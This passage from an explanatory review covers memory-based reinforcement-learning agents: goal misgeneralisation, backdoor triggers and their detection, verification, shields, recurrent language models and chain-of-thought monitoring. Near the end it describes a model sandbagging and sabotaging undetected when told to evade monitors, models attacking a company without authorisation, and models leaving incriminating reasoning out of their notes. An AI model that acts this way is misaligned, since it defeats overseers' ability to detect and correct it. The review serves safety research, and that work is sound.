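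Shah and colleagues use the word "goal" only to describe behaviour, though one could object that it reads too much into a habit of following. In their sense, a system's behaviour fits a goal if it performs that task well without further training. Nothing inside the system has to represent the goal or search for ways to achieve it, as a learned inner optimiser would. This use of the word helps us predict that the agent will do well with a good guide and badly with a bad one. But it is imprecise, because "stay near the partner" and "learn the partner's route" fit the behaviour equally well until the partner leaves. After that, only the second explains why the agent keeps going. Even then, Bhoopchand and colleagues don't know whether the agent remembers a path through the landscape or an order of colours. To find out, they suggest moving the spheres at the moment the expert leaves.

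The agent's abilities are a harder problem for Shah and colleagues' description. To succeed with an anti-expert, the agent has to find the right order by trial and error. The final agent couldn't solve the task when an episode had no expert, so it may have lacked the ability to find the order itself as well as having the wrong goal. The researchers don't report whether brief retraining would have brought that ability out. But even without it, the agent could have avoided a negative score by no longer entering spheres, as the agent trained without an expert did.

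Following the expert was the best policy in training, so one could also object that the agent did nothing wrong. Bhoopchand and colleagues call the result "unsurprising", since the agent had met only near-perfect experts. The failure could not be predicted from the training scores, because following the expert and pursuing the intended goal earn the same reward as long as the expert is right. The reward function was correct throughout, even with the anti-expert, which distinguishes this case from specification gaming.

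That distinction is harder to draw when people supply the reward. *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a follow-up post on the DeepMind paper, discusses OpenAI's language model InstructGPT. The model gave advice on robbing a grocery store, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. The people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded such advice. The case is goal misgeneralisation only if they would have preferred a refusal.

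The post also reports that the sphere agent failed without any special effort from the researchers, while they had to adjust one of their other examples considerably before it worked as a demonstration. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that examples designed to fail give little information about how common such failures are.

### More varied training

The obvious remedy is to include training situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. For the sphere agent, Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a mix of experts, some unreliable or pursuing other aims, but they didn't test this.

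Shah and colleagues did test the remedy in CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an LSTM agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it was apparently touching the coin only by accident. Placing the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent look for it anywhere.

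In another of their games, agents had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps learned to value shields, because monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so they missed apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps solved the problem. This fix only required longer episodes, but in general developers have to guess in advance which features of training will later change.

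### Searching for the levels that matter

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a training method that looks for such situations automatically. In the simplest task, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

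Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in one of every 1,000 training levels, and finding it earns 1 point. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points per level on average, too little for ordinary training to correct reliably. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of levels after release, the same mouse loses up to 0.9 points per level on average.

The alternative is to train on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the return of the current policy:

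$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary chooses levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to make that regret as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\, \max_\theta\, G(\pi;\theta)$$

If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in levels where the cheese isn't in the corner, so the adversary picks these levels until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return after release, for any mixture of the levels the adversary could choose. Ordinary training on average return has no such guarantee when the revealing levels make up a share of $\varepsilon$ or less. The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole level. When part of the level is hidden, as the order of the spheres is, some regret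 is unavoidable and the guarantee is somewhat weaker.

In practice the method helped but didn't always work. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were revealing in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third. In the cheese task, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were revealing. The best method could edit levels and calculate regret exactly, and it worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

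The best possible return is usually unknown, so the adversary has to estimate it, for example from the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. In a task with keys and chests, using this estimate made the level-editing method do worse than ordinary training. The adversary also needs access to levels that reveal the flaw, and the reward in those levels must be correct. For the sphere agent, the developers would have had to let the adversary control the expert's route, because it couldn't have produced an anti-expert by changing only the landscape.

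### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether one can predict an agent's goals from how it was trained. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents had one goal, such as a red cross, and 96 had one goal followed by another. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, often ones the agent had never encountered, by putting both objects in a maze and recording which the agent reached first.

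The agents chose fairly consistently between such pairs, although nothing in training required it. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

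To explain these patterns, they built a simple model in which each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value $v$ is the sum of the two. If the agent reaches one of two objects, the probability that it is A rather than B is

$$\frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A} + e^{v_B}}$$

Training raises the goal's value to a fixed level. In a simplified version, that level is 4, all values start at 0, and each increase is split equally between colour and shape.

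| Training | Red | Cross | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red plus only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A red plus is already worth 2 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training adds only 2 more, split equally between red and plus. The early goal therefore raises the value of the shared colour and leaves less value for the new shape to gain. The agent ends up valuing a red cross at 5 and a red plus at 4, so it should choose its old goal over its current one about 73% of the time. In the full model, the agent can also learn about some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another.

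Brown and Young fitted the full model to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze. The model describes all of them with the same 57 adjustable numbers, while each agent has 4.8 million weights. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the model probably doesn't fully capture how order matters. They also trained only one agent for each training history, and used the same kind of maze for all of them.

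### The same failure without memory

Brown and Young's agents were convolutional networks, which process each image with no memory of earlier steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents also had no LSTM. They took this design from the researchers who first demonstrated the CoinRun failure. CoinRun agents have learned the wrong goal both with and without an LSTM, so goal misgeneralisation doesn't require recurrence.

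Memory can prolong the failure. A memoryless agent that had learned to follow a bad guide would have no route to repeat once the guide was gone. The sphere agent kept repeating the wrong route after the guide was removed, so an operator would also have to clear its hidden state to stop it.

To correct the mistake, an agent also needs memory. The penalty for a wrong sphere appears only briefly in its input, and the agent has to remember it to avoid following the same guide later. The sphere agent could remember a route for thousands of steps and probably had the capacity to remember a few penalties too, but it never trained in episodes where doing so would have earned more reward.

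## Testing and verifying an agent that has memory

The sphere agent's fault appeared when researchers gave it a history unlike those in training. Testing it only with guides that knew the way would never have revealed the fault. The number of possible histories is enormous. With ten possible observations at each step, for example, there are $10^{20}$ sequences of 20 steps, and the agent may respond differently to each. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 3,200 years.

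In practice, testers run a sample of episodes. If an agent completes $n$ independent episodes without failing, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, which is 0.1% for 3,000 episodes. This holds only if later episodes resemble the tests. An opponent looking for a weakness, such as an adversarial policy trained against a game-playing agent, will steer the agent into situations unlike those in the tests.

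### Hidden triggers

Researchers have shown that someone who controls an LSTM agent's training can deliberately plant a fault in it. The agent behaves normally until a trigger appears, then acts on its memory of that trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

One defence filters the agent's observations and removes anything that doesn't fit recordings of normal play. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tested this defence on the Atari game Breakout. The filter removed a white square in the corner of the screen but failed to correct a missing brick, which looks like a normal part of the game. The defence also took several days to run, longer than the agent's training.

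They then tried to detect triggers from the agent's internal activity. Their agent had to cross a grid containing a river of lava, and it walked into the lava when some of the lava squares formed a cross. Without the cross, it succeeded about 95% of the time, about as often as a normal agent. The detector learned each neuron's usual range from 10,000 clean episodes and raised an alarm when too many neurons were outside their range. It caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and gave a false alarm in 3% of normal ones. A fallback, such as a human operator, could take over after an alarm.

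If one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, this detector would still give about 30 false alarms for every correct one. Vyas and colleagues also chose the best of many settings by testing them on the trigger itself, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. Their agent was a convolutional network without memory, and they tested detection in only one small environment. An agent with an LSTM might act on a trigger long after it has disappeared, so a detector would have to catch the trigger when it appears or find its trace in the hidden state. Resetting the memory might erase that trace, but the agent would still respond to the next trigger.

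### Reducing the memory to a few states

A hidden state of continuous numbers can take endlessly many values, but the policy may need to distinguish only a few of them. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert a recurrent policy into a finite-state machine, a table that gives the next memory state for each current state and observation. Their method has four steps:

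1. They run the trained policy and record its hidden states and its processed observations.
2. They train two small networks to compress these recordings and reconstruct them. The units in the compressed layer can output only −1, 0 or 1.
3. They insert both networks into the policy, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through the compressed layers. If the policy gets worse, they train it further to match the original's action probabilities.
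4. They run the new policy, list every transition between compressed states, and merge states that always lead to the same behaviour.

To get outputs of −1, 0 or 1, each compressed unit applies the function

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

and rounds the result. The function is flat around zero, which makes it easier for a unit to settle on 0.

For example, a T-maze policy might have one memory cell that starts at 0, moves to 0.9 after a north sign or −0.9 after a south sign, and keeps 99% of its content at each step. Rounding the cell's value gives three memory states.

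| Memory state | Observation | Action | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | North sign | Forward | 1 |
| 0 | South sign | Forward | −1 |
| 1 | Corridor | Forward | 1 |
| −1 | Corridor | Forward | −1 |
| 1 | Junction | Turn north | 1 |
| −1 | Junction | Turn south | −1 |

The table shows that the machine turns the right way in a corridor of any length. (In Koul and colleagues' version each state has a single action, so walking and turning would need separate states.) The machine rounds its memory to 1 or −1 at every step, so the sign never fades. The original network is less reliable, because after 1,000 steps its cell would probably hold too little of the sign to determine the turn. A proof that the machine always turns correctly would therefore not apply to the network. The table also has no row for a second sign halfway along the corridor, because none of the recorded episodes contained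 one.

Koul and colleagues applied the method to six Atari agents, each with a GRU of 32 units. The table shows the best-scoring machine for each game.

| Game | Original score | Machine's score | Memory states | Distinct observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 13 | 79 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 6 | 27 |
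| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 8 | 30 |

The Pong machine has three states, one for each action, and the current observation alone determines the next state, so the agent made no real use of its memory despite having a recurrent network. The Bowling agent instead ignored the screen. It played a fixed opening sequence and then repeated a loop of actions, which the researchers say isn't obvious from watching the agent play. The strategy worked because their version of the game was deterministic, and a small change could presumably have made the agent fail.

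The conversion can lose necessary behavior, as it did in Breakout. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. This moment was rare in the recordings, and the compressed networks reconstructed it poorly, so the machine never pressed the button and the game timed out. This is a serious weakness for safety because the dangerous moments in an agent's work may also be rare.

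### Proofs over a fixed number of steps

Formal verification aims to prove that an agent satisfies a stated property in every possible case. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) does this by unrolling the recurrent network into one copy per time step, as in backpropagation through time. The unrolled network has no loop and behaves exactly like the recurrent one for as many steps as there are copies.

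Their units compute $y = \max(0, x)$, which can be written with a yes-or-no variable $\delta$ and a large constant $M$:

$$y \ge x,\qquad y \ge 0,\qquad y \le x + M(1-\delta),\qquad y \le M\delta$$

If $\delta = 1$, these inequalities force $y = x$, and if $\delta = 0$, they force $y = 0$. The environment's rules become similar inequalities. A standard solver then searches for a starting position from which the agent breaks the property. If there is none, the property holds for that number of steps.

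Akintunde and colleagues tested an agent with 16 recurrent units that had to keep a pendulum upright. They checked whether the pendulum could fall more than a given angle to the left within up to eight steps. With the faster of two methods for unrolling the network, every check took less than 32 seconds. In one case, the solver found that the agent would push an upright pendulum to the left three times in a row and let it fall. An average score over test episodes might not have revealed this failure.

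Verification quickly becomes harder as the number of steps grows. According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), unrolling $n$ memory units over $t$ steps adds $(t-1)\,n$ units, and verification becomes exponentially harder as the network grows. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) compared methods on a simulated Moon lander with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The 2019 method took more than two hours to check five steps and failed to finish six within the 10,000-second limit. The paper's own method checked ten steps in less than ten minutes. It first estimates the range of values each unit can take, which fixes the values of many of the yes-or-no variables in advance.

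Hosseini and colleagues also proved properties with no time limit, for the first time for agents of this kind. They look for a set $I$ of combinations of environment state and hidden state that contains every possible start and satisfies

$$e(I) \subseteq I,$$

where $e$ advances the agent and its environment by one step. The system can then never leave $I$, so if every combination in $I$ is safe, the agent is safe forever. In this way, they proved that an agent with two layers of 16 units would keep a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. With a single layer of 32 units, two of four checks ran out of time. No method can settle every question of this kind, so the answer is sometimes "unknown". The proofs also apply to a simplified environment in which straight segments replace the curved functions of the real physics.

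### Checking an extracted controller

Instead of verifying the network, one can verify a finite-state machine extracted from it. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, combine such a machine, which they call a controller, with a complete model of the environment. Each situation is a pair of an environment state $s$ and a memory state $n$. The probability $p$ of eventually reaching the goal then satisfies

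$$p(s,n) = \sum_{s',n'} P(s',n' \mid s,n)\; p(s',n')$$

for every pair that is neither a success nor a failure. A program solves these equations together. For the three-state controller above, if the model includes a 2% chance of misreading the sign, the result is a success probability of exactly 0.98, without a single test episode.

If the probability is too low, the program identifies the situations responsible, and the method either trains the network further or gives the controller more memory states. The largest example was a robot avoiding obstacles in an environment with 160,000 states. The process took 8,173 seconds (just over two hours) and produced a controller with nine memory states and a success probability of 0.98. This guarantee covers the controller but not the original network.

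*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method that also handles larger environments. It trains a recurrent policy with PPO for about 23 minutes, then extracts a controller in another two to eight minutes. The controller replaces the network, so the guarantee applies to the policy in use.

In their largest model, a drone task with 520,000 states, the network succeeded in an estimated 61% of cases and a controller with three memory states in 58%. A leading solver that works directly from the model reached 40%, but it did better than both on a smaller task, rocks-16. The controllers fell further behind the networks when a single policy had to work in many versions of an environment. In one such task, the gap widened as the network improved. The researchers attributed this to the controller's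 limited memory, because the same extraction network with a continuous memory matched the original policy.

### Estimating how often a memory leads to a bad action

A more modest question is what share of an agent's possible hidden states in a given situation would lead it to a bad action. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that calculating this share exactly is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist, and they estimate it instead. During training, they record which hidden states occur in which situations, and they train a classifier to recognise plausible ones. They then generate random hidden states, keep those the classifier accepts, and count how many lead to the bad action.

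Selecting plausible hidden states makes a large difference to the measured collision rate. In a 4×4 grid with obstacles, 24% of all random hidden states led to a collision, but only 1.4% of the plausible ones did. In an 8×8 grid, 13% of the plausible states led to a collision, although the agents had trained well. An exact calculation that used the same classifier gave almost the same figure, but took 1,050 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for sampling. With a 16×16 grid and 12 GRU units, the exact calculation didn't finish in 45 minutes. The sampling method worked with up to 32 units and took less than a tenth of a second.

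The 13% is not a crash rate, because the method counts every plausible hidden state equally, however often it occurs in use. The classifier also learns from training histories, so it may reject the unusual hidden states that an unfamiliar event would produce. Rare failures are a further problem. To estimate a share to within $\varepsilon$ with 99% confidence, the sampling alone requires

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 200}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

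hidden states. That is about 6,600 for an error of 2 percentage points and about 265 million for an error of 0.01 points. In the 16×16 grid, the estimate was 0.8% with a margin of 2.6 points, so the true share could be zero or more than 3%.

### How far this is from OpenAI Five

The Moon lander's policy has about 3,400 weights, judging by the size of its layers. OpenAI Five has 159 million, about 47,000 times as many. The number of steps widens the gap. Unrolling the lander's 64 recurrent units over ten steps adds 576 units, while unrolling OpenAI Five's 4,096 LSTM units over the 20,000 decisions in a match would add about 82 million, not counting the gates or the rest of the network. The gates also use curved functions, which a solver of this kind can only approximate.

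Extracting a controller avoids part of this problem, because Hudák and colleagues' method only needs to observe what the network does, whatever its size. The obstacle is then the size of the environment model. A model with 520,000 states can distinguish the combinations of about 19 independent yes-or-no facts, whereas OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at every decision.

### Shields

A shield doesn't try to prove anything about the network. It checks the agent's possible actions at every step and blocks the unsafe ones. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, explain what it needs when the agent can't observe the full state. The shield has to keep its own record of the past, in the form of a set $B$ of all the states the environment could be in. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new set is

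$$B' = \{\,s' : O(s',a,o) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ T(s,a,s') > 0 \ \text{ for some } s \in B\,\}$$

This is the belief-state update without the probabilities. The shield allows an action only if the agent will still have some way to stay safe, whatever it observes next.

Suppose a robot is in a row of four cells, with a staircase beyond cell 4. Its moves always succeed, and only cell 1 looks different from the rest. The shield keeps a list of the robot's possible positions, which at first contains cells 2 and 4. It allows a move west but blocks a move east, which would take the robot onto the staircase if it were in cell 4, even if that is very unlikely. If the robot moves west and recognises cell 1, the list shrinks to that cell. The robot can then move east to cell 2, where its view is the same as at the start, but the shield now allows it to continue east. The shield's decision depends on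 the history, as a recurrent policy's does, but anyone can read the shield's memory.

To build a shield, developers need a definition of the states to avoid and a list of every transition that could occur, but not the transitions' probabilities. If they leave out a real possibility, such as a wheel that slips, the guarantee no longer holds. Listing impossible transitions just makes the shield stricter, as long as it only has to avoid bad states. If it also has to keep the goal within reach, the list must be exact.

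If the list is correct, the agent is safe from its first training episode. Carr and colleagues report that agents without a shield sometimes acted unsafely even after training, and that giving an agent the set of possible states without blocking any actions didn't guarantee safety. In their experiments, agents trained with a shield stayed safe when the researchers gradually removed it, but this isn't guaranteed. In the worst case, the time to compute a shield grows exponentially with the number of states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) is recent work on building shields from smaller parts.

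A shield works the same way for a network of any size. It would also stop an agent with a hidden trigger from walking into lava, even if nobody had detected the trigger, because it checks only where an action could lead. But a shield can prevent a failure only if some policy is certain to avoid that failure. For example, it can keep a robot off a staircase by making the robot keep its distance. It could not have prevented OpenAI Five's losses to the team that beat it ten times, because no Dota policy is certain to win against a strong opponent.

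## Language models with recurrent parts trained by reinforcement learning

OpenAI Five stored its memory as thousands of unlabelled numbers, which researchers could read only in part, using trained probes. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years ago researchers expected advanced agents to be black boxes of this kind. Language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve hard problems instead do much of the work in written notes that people can read. Some newer designs add hidden recurrent parts, which can make a model cheaper to run or more capable, but some of these parts could also make it harder to monitor.

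### Notes as a recurrent memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a standard transformer, each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which can also use stored vectors for all earlier tokens. The model therefore stores more vectors as the text grows, rather than keeping a hidden state of fixed size.

Information in this record moves only upwards. Layer 5's output for an earlier token can affect layer 6 for the current token, but not layer 5 or below. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, the network has to write down an intermediate result, which then enters at the first layer as part of the text. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can chain up to 100,000 layers of computation, but the chain has to pass through the written tokens.

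Researchers call these notes the chain of thought. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes them as a recurrence step in natural language, which people and weaker but more trusted models can read. The notes start out readable because the model first learned from human writing. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer, so it strengthens whatever notes lead to correct answers, even if they are incomplete or misleading.

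### A fixed-size memory in MiniMax-M1

Long notes take a lot of computation, because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The Chinese company MiniMax reduced the computation by replacing most of the attention layers with linear recurrent layers, which are related to the linear networks that other researchers have tested in games and control tasks. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes the resulting model, which has 456 billion parameters and uses 45.9 billion of them for each token.

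Each attention layer turns token $t$ into a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. Ordinary attention compares the query with every earlier key, so it has to keep them all. Linear attention keeps only a matrix $S_t$. Leaving out details of scaling, its rule is

$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{output}_t = S_t\,q_t$$

The matrix is a hidden state that stays the same size however long the text becomes, and its old entries fade at the rate $\lambda$. MiniMax-M1 has seven blocks with this kind of state for every block with ordinary attention, which keeps a record of all the earlier text.

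The model can't use this hidden memory to carry out a long calculation without writing out the steps. Each update only scales down the old contents and adds something new, and the result goes to the next layer, as a stored attention vector does. An LSTM passes its memory through nonlinear functions at every step, so it can keep working on an intermediate result without writing anything.

According to MiniMax, its model needs about a quarter of the computation of DeepSeek-R1, an ordinary transformer, to generate 100,000 tokens. That figure is theoretical, and the two models differ in other ways. The full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 processors, which cost $534,700 to rent. That excludes the earlier training, in which the model learned to predict text.

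### Keeping the word "wait"

MiniMax trained the model on roughly 160,000 problems, most of them in mathematics, logic and programming. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward $R_i$ compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, those two get an advantage of 1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each. This method, called GRPO, doesn't need the value function that PPO uses.

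GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far one batch can change a probability. In MiniMax's early experiments, this limit reduced what the model learned from words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark the point where it reconsiders. These words were rare at first, and when they appeared in a correct answer, the first update raised their probabilities past the limit. MiniMax updated the model 16 times on each batch, but these words didn't contribute to the later updates.

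MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, limits the weight of each token instead of dropping the token:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min(\rho_t,\,1+\varepsilon)\;A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is again the new probability divided by the old one, $h_t$ is the text so far, and training treats the first factor as a constant. The word "wait" therefore keeps contributing to every update, with a capped weight. The problem was especially severe in the hybrid model, but the remedy evidently isn't specific to recurrence, since on an ordinary transformer CISPO matched a competing method, DAPO, in half as many training steps.

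MiniMax reports several other training failures, and recurrence probably explains only some of them:

- Gradients exploded when the company lengthened the training texts too quickly. MiniMax blames the different rates at which early and late recurrent layers forget, and solved the problem by lengthening the texts in four stages, from 32,000 tokens to a million.
- The software for generating text and the software for training gave different probabilities for the same tokens, and the reward stopped rising. MiniMax hadn't seen this in smaller models with ordinary attention, but it traced most of the error to the output layer and fixed it there with more precise arithmetic.
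- When MiniMax raised the limit on answers from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the ends of long answers turned into garbled text. Wrong answers had grown longer faster than correct ones, so the penalties piled up at the end. Any transformer trained this way could have the same problem.

For open-ended questions, another model scored the answers, and it gave longer ones higher scores regardless of quality. An agent can exploit this by padding its answers, which would be specification gaming. MiniMax monitored for answers that grew longer without getting better, and recalibrated the scoring model when it found them.

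The table compares the finished model with ordinary transformers from the same period, all of them well behind the best models of late 2026. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | MiniMax-M1 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 86.0 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 85.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.0 | 55.9 | 73.1 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 56.0 | 49.2 | 57.6 | 34.4 |
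| OpenAI-MRCR (finding items in 128,000 tokens) | 73.4 | 35.8 | 51.5 | 27.7 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 18.5 | 30.1 | 27.8 | 11.0 |

MiniMax-M1 did best at finding items in a long text, a task one might expect to be hardest for a model whose memory fades. This may be because every eighth block keeps the full record of the text, and because the model was trained on much longer texts than most. The results show that a mostly recurrent language model can be competitive after large-scale reinforcement learning. We can't tell from them what the recurrent layers added, because the four models differ in size and training data.

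### Thinking before each word

Another way to add recurrence is to repeat layers before the model chooses a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built such a model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers, the prelude $P$, turn the text $x$ into vectors $e$. A block $R$ of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two final layers predict the next token:

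$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \text{random}, \qquad s_i = R(e,\, s_{i-1})$$

With 32 repetitions, the model's eight layers act like $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers. The Sokoban network also ran its layers repeatedly before each move, but it carried its hidden state to the next move. The language model's loop starts afresh from random numbers.

Starting from a random state and supplying $e$ at every repetition makes the loop more likely to settle on the same result from any starting point. In a one-number version, $s_i = 0.5\,s_{i-1} + e$, the result approaches $2e$, and only 0.4% of the starting value remains after eight repetitions.

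During training, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of repetitions at random and sent errors back through only the last eight. Running the finished model with more repetitions improved its results on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes dramatically, up to the amount of computation that a 50-billion-parameter model would use, though it did not necessarily perform as well as a model of that size. Simple questions needed fewer repetitions than mathematical problems. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a comparison in which a shallow looped transformer nearly matched an ordinary one of the same total depth on arithmetic and reasoning.

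*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that replaces some of a model's written reasoning with vectors. The model's last hidden vector becomes its next input, with no token in between. This vector can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model doesn't have to choose one as it would when writing a token. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that require a lot of searching.

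A vector can also carry far more information than a token. Geiping and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so one token conveys at most 16 bits. Its hidden vector has 5,280 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold up to 84,480 bits. A person can't read any of this information directly.

Neither system was trained by reinforcement learning. Geiping and colleagues trained theirs to predict the next token, and Coconut learned from problems with written solutions. Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance that runs all its layers four times per token. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) reports that one existing method, which spreads the reward over all four passes, lowered Ouro's scores on all five benchmarks, by 11 points on average. The probabilities predicted by the first pass had become much more concentrated. Although the paper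 proposes a rival method, its results suggest that it isn't obvious how to reward the hidden steps.

| System | What carries the reasoning forward | Trained by reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reasoning model | Written text | Yes |
| MiniMax-M1 | Written text, with a fixed-size memory in most layers | Yes |
| Geiping and colleagues' model | Hidden vectors within each token, then text | No |
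| Coconut | Hidden vectors in place of some tokens | No |
| Ouro | Hidden vectors within each token, then text | In later studies |

The looped models with public weights released so far are still small, at 1 to 3.5 billion parameters according to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026). Looping reduces the text a model generates but doesn't save time, because each repetition has to wait for the one before. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that standard software stores a separate set of attention vectors for each repetition, so memory use also grows. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), a successor to Coconut, refines a fixed set of hidden vectors in parallel instead of producing them one at a time.

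### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that written reasoning gives developers a rare chance to spot an intention to misbehave. Their co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and recommend monitoring this reasoning alongside other safety methods.

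*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that on sufficiently difficult tasks a model has to write its reasoning down, which makes the reasoning hard to hide. Planning elaborate sabotage of a computer system would probably be such a task. This argument depends on the model having a limited number of layers, and hidden recurrence weakens it by letting the model do more computation before it has to write.

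OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. Written reasoning also helped investigators after several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation in July 2026. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, that it was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened.

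### What the text leaves out

The main reply is that written reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's behaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The text may omit the relevant information, the text may include it in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion even when the information is clear. Omission is the hardest to deal with, because even a better monitor can't recover information that isn't in the text.

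OpenAI's tests suggest that this problem is growing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' poor control over their notes as reassuring. Six months later, the company released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed rather than what it tends to do, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall.

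OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) separates some of the causes. Better text prediction in pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without notes, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase models' control over their notes. Hidden recurrence can therefore weaken monitoring by making notes less necessary, and reinforcement learning can weaken it by making them less trustworthy. OpenAI acknowledges that both measures are indirect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported a similar trend in the British government institute's tests of unreleased models.

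Researchers disagree about whether to train the notes. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise them, since a model punished for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave such plans out of its notes. The company once broke this rule by accident and concluded that the effects were probably small. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern raised by the accident. *Monitorability Is Trainable* instead rewards notes that help a monitor predict the model's behaviour. This made the notes more informative and more faithful, but the paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion.

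### What is known about Astra

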